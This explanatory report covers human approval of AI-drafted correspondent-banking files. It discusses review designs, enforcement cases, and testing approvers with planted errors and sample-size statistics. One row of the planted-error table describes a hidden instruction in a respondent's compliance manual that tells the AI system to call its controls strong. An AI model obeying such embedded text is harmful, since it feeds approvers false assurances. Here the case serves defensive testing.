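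A bank can make this less likely by making each approver solely accountable for part of the case. For instance, the business approver could confirm that the expected payments make commercial sense, and the compliance approver could confirm that the respondent's controls match its risks. Both still have to judge the whole decision, but if the sanctions screening turns out never to have worked, the compliance approver can't claim to have left that to the business.

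### Blind or sequential review

In a sequential review, the second approver sees the first one's decision and reasons. This saves time and lets the second approver concentrate on doubtful points, but it also encourages them to agree with the first. In a blind review, each approver records a view before seeing the other's. This should make their judgments less correlated, but both have to do the full review.

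People can discuss a case together and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 mistakes that nurses could have caught when they double-checked the medicine. They caught none, even though in 14 cases they discussed the step that was wrong.

A policy that only asks for independence may achieve little, as the Sydney hospital found. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on how well nurses follow such rules, warns that a documented double check may not have been independent. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. If the bank's software already hides the AI recommendation until an approver has recorded a provisional view, it can hide the first approver's decision from the second in the same way.

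In the Marava example, Hoffmann signed nearly five hours after Albrecht. If he could already see that a member of senior management had approved the bank, his signature is weaker evidence that the decision was right.

### Different evidence

Blind review does not help if both approvers read the same faulty summary. The bank could give one of them the AI-written fact sheet and the other the original documents. In the earlier example, the summary left out the decisive page in a fifth of cases, and about 21 per cent of wrong recommendations got past both approvers. If the second approver read the originals and missed 30 per cent independently of the first, only 9 per cent would get past both.

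Splitting the evidence between approvers can itself cause errors. An owner named in one document may also appear as a payer in the transaction data, and an approver who sees only one of these sources has no reason to be suspicious. Both approvers should see the complete file before making a final decision, even if they start from different parts of it.

People can also shape the evidence that reaches the second approver. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers, whose pay or promotion depended partly on lending volume, proposed higher ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. The credit officers expected this and lowered some of the ratings. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that were hardest to check. Overall,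 the second approval did not make the ratings more informative.

Relying on figures instead of opinions may not prevent manipulation. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost 250,000 retail loan applications and found that loan officers with volume-based incentives manipulated ratings even when a model computed them from hard information alone. A relationship manager could similarly skew a respondent's file by choosing which documents to upload before the AI system drafts it, so the second approver should be able to ask the respondent for documents directly.

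### Different reporting lines

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) provides the clearest evidence that a second approver can improve banking decisions. It covers about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank, where loan officers could approve safer applications alone but needed a risk manager's approval for riskier ones. The bank paid loan officers for volume and risk managers a fixed salary, and it held risk management responsible for excessive defaults.

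Berg compared loans just above and just below the threshold for a second approval, and also used a change in the threshold in May 2009. He found that involving a risk manager as the second approver cut the default rate by more than half. The risk managers still approved about 80 per cent of the applications they saw. In one case, a risk manager rejected a couple's application because nobody had budgeted for repairs that their old house clearly needed and that the loan officer had an incentive to overlook.

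A default rate measures only the loans a bank makes, so it doesn't show how many sound borrowers the risk managers turned away. Mortgage lenders also learn within a couple of years which borrowers default, but a correspondent may never find out that it was wrong about a respondent.

Berg argues that two people with opposing goals raise arguments that one person would leave unspoken. That fits a profitable respondent, which the business wants to keep and compliance may want to drop. It fits much less well for a small Pacific bank whose account earns almost nothing. Neither approver has much reason to defend the account, so both may vote to close it even though they have separate reporting lines. In such cases, the correspondent bank could ask a committee member to argue for keeping the respondent and to find out what its customers would lose.

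Separate reporting lines may also make it easier to check a colleague's work. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), participants could report their own performance honestly or cheat for money, and a leader could check their reports. People saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent. In the second of two studies, this goodwill came from cheating that also benefited the leader. An approver who reopens a colleague's file may likewise lose some goodwill, which matters more if the colleague also decides the approver's bonus.

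### An AI system as the second reader

The largest test of using AI to decide when a second person is needed comes from breast cancer screening. In standard double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to double reading or to a system in which AI assessed the risk in each mammogram and sent it to one radiologist or two accordingly. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

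Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings because radiologists missed them or they were not yet visible at the last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

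ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12 per cent reduction, but the range of plausible values runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial does establish that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure. Interim results had also shown a 44 per cent reduction in the radiologists' screen-reading workload.

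The experiments with planted errors found that wrong AI suggestions can mislead individual radiologists, but in this trial the system as a whole still did better. The AI examined the mammogram itself and the radiologists could see the same image, which may have helped. The trial tested the triage and the marking together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

A correspondent could copy part of this arrangement. A second AI system, from a different developer, would process the respondent's original documents without access to the first system's draft. If the two systems' findings differed on an important fact, the case would go to a second human approver even if the bank's rules required only one.

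Using AI to remove an approver is harder to justify. Researchers could check MASAI's results against cancers that doctors later diagnosed, but a correspondent bank has few confirmed cases of respondents it wrongly kept or dropped. Without them, it can't tell whether the files its AI system rates as low-risk really are.

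## How approval gates are tested and examined

A supervisor can usually tell from a respondent's file whether somebody approved the relationship, but it is much harder to tell whether the approver could have refused or whether the approval improved the decision. The published enforcement cases in correspondent banking mostly concern missing approvals and poor due diligence, and the ones described here predate AI-written files. A bank therefore has to run its own tests to find out whether its approvers catch wrong recommendations.

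### Fourteen files at Ghana International Bank

Ghana International Bank, a Ghanaian-owned bank in London, served 51 respondents at its peak, 28 of them in Ghana. The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2022) covers 2012 to 2016, when £9.5 billion flowed between the bank and its respondents. The bank took on 14 new respondents in that period, and the law required senior management to approve each one before the relationship began.

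Three of the 14 files had no approval at all. Six more had a signature that was illegible or that the bank could not match to a person. One approval came the day after the bank finished onboarding the respondent. Another was conditional on a reference that never appeared on the file, but the bank took on the respondent anyway. The FCA found no fault with the sign-off on the other three files.

Some of the six unidentifiable signatures may have belonged to senior managers, but the bank could not prove it. An electronic gate would prevent most of these faults, because it ties each approval to a named user and can block an account from opening without that approval. It would catch the missing reference only if someone had entered that requirement in a form the software could check.

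The due diligence behind the signatures was no better. The bank did not search for bad press about 11 of the 14 respondents, and it had no evidence that it had received or assessed information about the anti-money laundering controls of 12 of the 14. In 2014 it accepted a respondent without learning that the respondent's directors or owners had faced bribery allegations a year earlier, a failure that a prompt, legible signature would not have corrected.

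The bank also tested its own files, but the test was too narrow and gave misleading results. After its internal auditor warned in December 2014 that the bank had no process for periodic reviews, staff went through 46 respondents' files. Apart from checking whether each file held the respondent's anti-money laundering policy, they looked only for the basic checks that apply to any customer. They did not check whether the file covered expected payment volumes, the respondent's reputation or the quality of its supervision. By November 2016 the bank considered all but one of the files fully corrected. The FCA concluded that they could not have been, because staff had not looked for the missing information.

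Under another control, one employee reviewed the statements of all high-risk customers every quarter until September 2015. The employee recorded that the check had taken place, but not which transactions it covered or what they found. An examiner cannot tell from such a record whether the check was careful.

The FCA fined the bank £5,829,900. It first calculated a fine of about £3.3 million, multiplied that by 2.5 because it did not think the smaller sum would deter this bank or others, and then took off 30 per cent because the bank settled early. The FCA imposed the fine even though it detected no money laundering, so a correspondent cannot defend a weak gate by pointing out that nothing went wrong.

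### Approved files that were still wrong

Westpac had two approvers for every file. Under the process described in AUSTRAC's *Statement of Agreed Facts and Admissions* (2020), which Australia's anti-money laundering regulator and Westpac submitted jointly to the Federal Court, a relationship manager and a network manager reviewed and approved each due diligence workbook. Between November 2013 and November 2019 Westpac carried out 48 of these assessments on 16 respondents. It admitted that all 48 were inadequate. (The A$1.3 billion penalty also covered other breaches, such as unreported international transfers.)

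Much of the trouble came from a scoring model that converted staff's choices from drop-down menus into a risk rating. Nine respondents had disclosed nested relationships, but their ratings did not reflect this, and the workbooks contained no proper assessment of the risk. The country where a bank was based made up 40 per cent of the score, and the procedures manual required staff to enter the parent bank's country instead of the respondent's own.

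An attentive approver could have caught some of the other errors. For two respondents, the workbook listed the country risk as extreme, yet all but one of their assessments rated it medium. Another respondent's overall rating fell from high to medium although Westpac had found new regulatory action against that respondent.

The flaws in the model and the manual were much harder to catch, because an approver who checked the workbook against the manual would have found that staff had followed the manual correctly. In January 2018 Westpac began to require a further signature from its financial crime staff, and in February it added a four-eyes review by a manager. Five of the 48 assessments were approved after that, and they were also inadequate. Approvers would have the same difficulty with an AI system that consistently applies a bad rule.

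At Deutsche Bank, by contrast, a senior compliance officer recommended closing the account of Danske Estonia, the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank, but Deutsche Bank kept it, New York's Department of Financial Services found in 2020. Senior managers also declined to follow compliance staff's advice about another respondent, FBME, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog. Between 2007 and 2015 Deutsche Bank cleared more than $267 billion for Danske Estonia, according to the regulator's order as quoted in OCCRP's *Deutsche Bank Fined for Dealings with Epstein and Money Laundering Banks*. The Federal Reserve Board (2023) later fined Deutsche Bank $186 million, partly over its controls and governance in the Danske Estonia relationship. Better training in spotting errors would have made little difference, because the compliance officer had already spotted the problem and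 could not stop the business from keeping the account.

### What a test has to establish

These cases call for three separate tests of an approval gate.

| Question | What a tester looks for | Published failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did approval occur? | A signature from an identifiable, authorised person, given before the decision took effect, with every condition met | Ghana International Bank |
| Was the approver able to disagree? | Access to the original documents, enough time, and refusals that actually stopped the decision | Deutsche Bank |
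| Did approval improve the decision? | Fewer or less harmful mistakes than the bank would have made without it | Westpac |

To find out whether approvers can disagree, a tester can list every refusal from the past year and trace what happened to each. If someone more senior reversed most of them, approvers have little power. If there were no refusals, the tester should walk through a trial refusal to see how many extra forms it takes and whether the release software actually stops. Confidential interviews can reveal pressure that the records don't show.

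To find out whether approval improves decisions, the bank needs to count the good recommendations that approvers reject as well as the bad ones they catch. Let e be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that approvers catch, and f the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly override. If every catch leads to the right decision, approval reduces the number of wrong decisions only when:

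e·c > (1 − e)·f

If the system is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases and approvers catch 70 per cent of its errors, they fix 3.5 decisions. If they also override 4 per cent of the 95 correct recommendations, they introduce 3.8 new errors. The bank then makes 5.3 wrong decisions, compared with 5 if it had always followed the system. As the system gets more accurate, it takes fewer mistaken overrides to cancel out the errors that approvers catch.

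The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they are not. Wrongly closing a respondent's only dollar account may do far more damage than wrongly keeping a restriction on the respondent for another month. A bank could reasonably accept some mistaken overrides to prevent one such closure, but it should decide how many before it sees the results.

### Sampling files

The most familiar method is file sampling, in which a reviewer checks a set of past decisions against the bank's rules and the original documents. This can reveal serious failings. In 2019 the FCA fined Standard Chartered £102,163,200 for failings in its correspondent banking and its branches in the United Arab Emirates. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the FCA relied on the bank's own internal review, which found that due diligence on respondents fell below the required standard in 88 per cent of cases. The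 correspondent banking breaches lasted from November 2010 to July 2013, according to the FCA (2019).

The sample should come from a list of live accounts and SWIFT authorisations, because a list of completed files leaves out any relationship that nobody reviewed. Westpac classified accounts as vostro or not by the computer system that held them, so its assessments ignored accounts that six of the 16 respondents used for some of their payments. Anyone who sampled only the workbooks could have missed those accounts, however many they read. The sample should also include cases in which the system recommended no change, because any missed warnings would be among them.

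A reviewer who uses the wrong checklist will pass bad files, as happened at Ghana International Bank. At Westpac, the flaws persisted even though an outside consultant examined 60 workbooks in 2012 and the bank's second line tested samples in 2014. Since November 2019, Westpac has required one team to check each workbook within a month and another to check a sample for correct ratings and complete approvals. AUSTRAC and Westpac agree that adopting these controls earlier would have revealed some of the problems sooner.

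For an AI-assisted file, the reviewer should redo at least one part of the work, such as the ownership chart, from the original documents before reading the system's version. File sampling is good at showing whether approval occurred and whether the evidence supported it. It reveals much less about the approver's thinking, because a well-written reason looks the same whether the approver worked it out or copied it.

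### Override rates and review times

The override rate, the share of recommendations that approvers reject or change, is easy to collect but also easy to misread, because it doesn't count the errors approvers miss. Suppose two banks each handle 1,000 recommendations a year and their approvers override 20. At the first bank, the system was wrong 20 times and the approvers caught every error. At the second, it was wrong 200 times and they caught only 20. Both banks have an override rate of 2 per cent, but the second still makes 180 wrong decisions.

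A high override rate is also ambiguous, since it can mean a poor system or approvers who distrust a good one. Changes in the rate and patterns in the overrides are more useful. If overrides fall from 8 per cent to 1 per cent within a few months and nobody has updated the system, the approvers may have stopped checking its recommendations. If approvers often exit respondents the system recommended keeping, but never keep those it recommended exiting, the bank should check whether fear of personal penalties is driving them. Either finding is a reason to read the files. The bank should not set a target for the override rate, because approvers can reach any target by changing details that don't matter.

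Review times can rule out a careful review but cannot prove one. A record of which documents the approver opened is somewhat better evidence. If an approver signs 50 files without opening an original document, the bank can be fairly sure that the approver relied on the summaries. But approvers who know about the measure can get around it by opening every document without reading it.

### Planting errors

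A seeded test case has a known right answer, which the other measures lack. The tester copies the file of an invented or former respondent, plants an error such as an expired licence, writes down what the approver should find, and sends the file through the gate as normal work. To count as a catch, the approver's reasons must identify the planted error. An approver who rejects the file because of the respondent's country has still missed the expired licence.

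| Error to plant | What the AI-written file states | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Confused entity | The respondent has no regulatory fines | The clean record belongs to its parent or to a bank with a similar name |
| Stale licence | The respondent holds a valid licence | The supervisor's register shows that it has expired |
| Omitted nested bank | No other banks use the account | The respondent's questionnaire names two |
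| Unsupported citation | An auditor tested sanctions screening, page 12 | Page 12 is about credit risk |
| Inflated allegation | A director has a fraud conviction | Police investigated and brought no charge |
| Outdated screening | No owner is on a sanctions list | The check took place before a new owner bought in |
| Hidden instruction | The respondent's controls are strong | Text in its compliance manual tells the AI system to write this |
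| Unreasonable conclusion | The bank should end the relationship | Every fact is right, but a restriction would control the risk |

Entity errors are a realistic kind of error to test, since Westpac's staff rated the parent's country instead of the respondent's. For a particular AI system, the best source of test errors is the list of corrections that analysts have already made to its drafts. Testers who invent errors tend to make them too obvious.

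Most test files that contain a wrong conclusion have no agreed correct answer, so a panel of experienced bankers needs to settle on one before the test. If the panel can't agree, the file is unsuitable for scoring.

If a tester plants an error before the analyst's check and the analyst removes it, the approvers never see it. To measure the approvers, a bank has to plant some errors after that check. It should also plant errors before it to measure the whole gate, because approvers may do badly on errors that almost never reach them.

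The tester must also include correct files, to count how often approvers wrongly refuse them. A test of 40 files, for instance, could have 20 with an error and 20 without. But that many errors probably makes approvers more alert than they are on an ordinary day. Planting an error in one of every 30 files is more realistic but takes longer to produce a result.

### How many cases a test needs

A bank that seeds 14 errors and sees its approvers catch all of them might conclude that the gate works. If the true miss rate is p and each case is independent, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains compatible with such a result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

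p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 14, this gives 19 per cent. Approvers who miss nearly one error in five would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all 14. The next table shows how many seeded errors a bank needs to rule out higher miss rates.

| Misses in the test | To show a miss rate below 20% | Below 10% | Below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 errors | 29 errors | 59 errors |
| One | 22 | 46 | 93 |
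| Two | 30 | 61 | 124 |

A bank should fix the number of cases in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the 95 per cent figure no longer holds.

Live decisions provide far less evidence than seeded ones because most contain no error to catch. Ghana International Bank took on 14 respondents in five years. If an AI system had prepared those files and got one in ten wrong, the approvers would have seen one or two wrong recommendations. For them to see 29, the bank would have needed about 290 new respondents, which would have taken about a century at that pace. The bank would also have had to find every error afterwards to know whether the approvers had missed any.

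Periodic reviews add more cases, so a correspondent with 2,000 reviews a year could hide 59 seeded test files among them, about one in every 34. A bank with 51 respondents could not do this, because the test files would outnumber the real ones. It could instead run a separate test session, though approvers would know it was a test, or share a set of invented files with other small correspondents.

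Averages can hide a weak approver or a type of error that approvers often miss. If five approvers each catch 12 out of 12 errors, the group has caught all 60, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that its overall miss rate is below 5 per cent. At the same confidence level, 12 catches show only that an individual approver's miss rate is below about 22 per cent. If five of the 60 errors were omitted nested banks, catching all five shows only that the group's miss rate for such omissions is below about 45 per cent.

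Comparing two designs takes even more seeded errors. If hiding the recommendation until the approver has formed a view raises the catch rate from 70 to 85 per cent, a bank needs about 120 seeded errors under each design for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few correspondents could manage this alone, so most will have to settle for finding serious weaknesses, which takes far fewer cases. If approvers miss six of the first ten omitted nested banks, the bank can tell it has a problem without testing another 50.

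### Replaying past decisions and reviewing in parallel

In a replay, approvers decide old cases again using only the information available at the time. For some of these cases, later events have made the right answer fairly clear, for example because the respondent admitted to laundering money. Westpac did something similar after the regulator sued it. It reassessed its respondents under a new method, starting with those named in the case. A bank that does this can compare the old ratings with the new ones and look for a common cause of the differences.

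The known outcomes used in a replay are one-sided because a bank seldom learns that it refused a good respondent. A gate tuned on them will get better at refusing. To correct for this, the bank should include in the replay respondents that it dropped and that have since worked with another correspondent for years without trouble. Their later record doesn't prove that the exit was a mistake, but it is a reason to reread the file.

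Hindsight can also distort replays of past decisions, because approvers remember scandals and a language model's training data may include reports about them. If a model recommends dropping Danske Estonia based on its 2013 file, the recommendation may reflect later newspaper coverage. Removing the names helps only a little if the file still describes an Estonian branch with large flows from Russia. Decisions more recent than the model's training data are safer to replay, although few will have a known outcome yet.

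In blind parallel review, a second team decides current cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the first team's decision. The bank acts only on the first team's decision and compares the two afterwards. This method comes closest to showing how the AI system changes decisions. If the team without AI keeps nine respondent banks that the team with AI would drop, someone should find out why.

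Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence that their decisions are right than it looks. If each team independently keeps 95 per cent of respondent banks, they will agree on about 91 per cent of cases by chance. They can also agree because both follow the same bad rule, as two teams using Westpac's manual would have done. When they disagree, neither is necessarily right, so the bank needs a third reader to examine the evidence before it counts either decision as an error.

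### Protecting real respondents during a test

If testers plant a false reason for ending a relationship and the approver misses it, the release software might close a real bank's account. Testers should use invented respondents, or copies of files that have no connection to a live account. The release software should also have a list of the test cases, hidden from approvers, and be set to take no action on them.

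A less obvious risk is that a careful approver will spread a test's false information outside the bank. Suppose a seeded file contains an invented report that police have raided a respondent, and the approver calls the respondent to check, as a good approver should. If the respondent is real, the call could start a rumour, and the prospect of losing dollar access was enough to cause a run at ABLV. Calls and emails about test cases have to reach the test team instead. For the same reason, the team must be able to stop a suspicious activity report before it leaves the bank, and must remove the invented allegation from every system after the test.

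Tests also take time from real cases. If an approver spends an afternoon on a seeded file while a respondent waits for a restriction to end, the test prolongs the wait. The bank can avoid this by pausing seeding while emergency decisions are open.

Experiments on live decisions need more caution. A bank could learn a good deal by randomly assigning one approver to half its respondents and two to the other half, but the respondents with one approver would be exposed to any extra mistakes without having agreed to it. The bank can learn nearly as much by having the second approver record a decision that does not take effect.

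A failed test may harm respondents even after it has ended. Ghana International Bank agreed in December 2016 to stop taking on new customers, and the restriction was still in place when the FCA announced the fine in 2022. Westpac stopped opening new correspondent accounts while it reassessed existing ones, and AUSTRAC records that the bank also cut its number of respondents to suit its commercial strategy and risk appetite. These steps may have been justified, but small respondents can lose access because of their correspondent's failings rather than their own. A bank that finds its gate unreliable should recheck the affected decisions, including past exits, before deciding to serve fewer banks.

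### Who should run the tests

The AI system's vendor and the people who built the gate know where it is likely to fail and can help write seeded cases. They should not choose the sample, score the answers or decide which results reach the board, because a poor result reflects on them. Internal audit is better placed to do these jobs, if it has someone who understands the system and can read its logs without asking the system's owner for an extract.

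Westpac's newer checks fall somewhat short of this. One of its two checking teams belongs to the same operations group that completes the workbooks, and the other sits in a business unit that helps to approve the relationships. These teams can catch ordinary mistakes quickly, but finding a flaw in the rating method is more likely to require someone who did not use or approve it. Westpac's internal audit had not fully covered the process during the years at issue.

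Independent testing achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. Ghana International Bank's internal auditor, an outside firm, reported in December 2014 that the bank had no process for periodic file reviews. It reported in November 2015 that the bank had no standard checklist in use, and in September 2016 that staff used checklists inconsistently and the annual review was still not formal. Each finding from a gate test should therefore have a named owner, a deadline and a repeat test. If the owner misses the deadline, the bank could require a second approver for that type of decision, or stop using the AI system for it until the repair is complete.

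The bank also has to decide how to respond when an approver misses a planted error. If a single miss affects their bonus, approvers will warn each other about test files and refuse anything doubtful. It would be fairer to show them the error soon afterwards, which also gives them feedback they rarely get in this work, and to check whether the gate itself is at fault when several people miss the same error. An approver who keeps missing errors that colleagues catch should stop approving until they improve.
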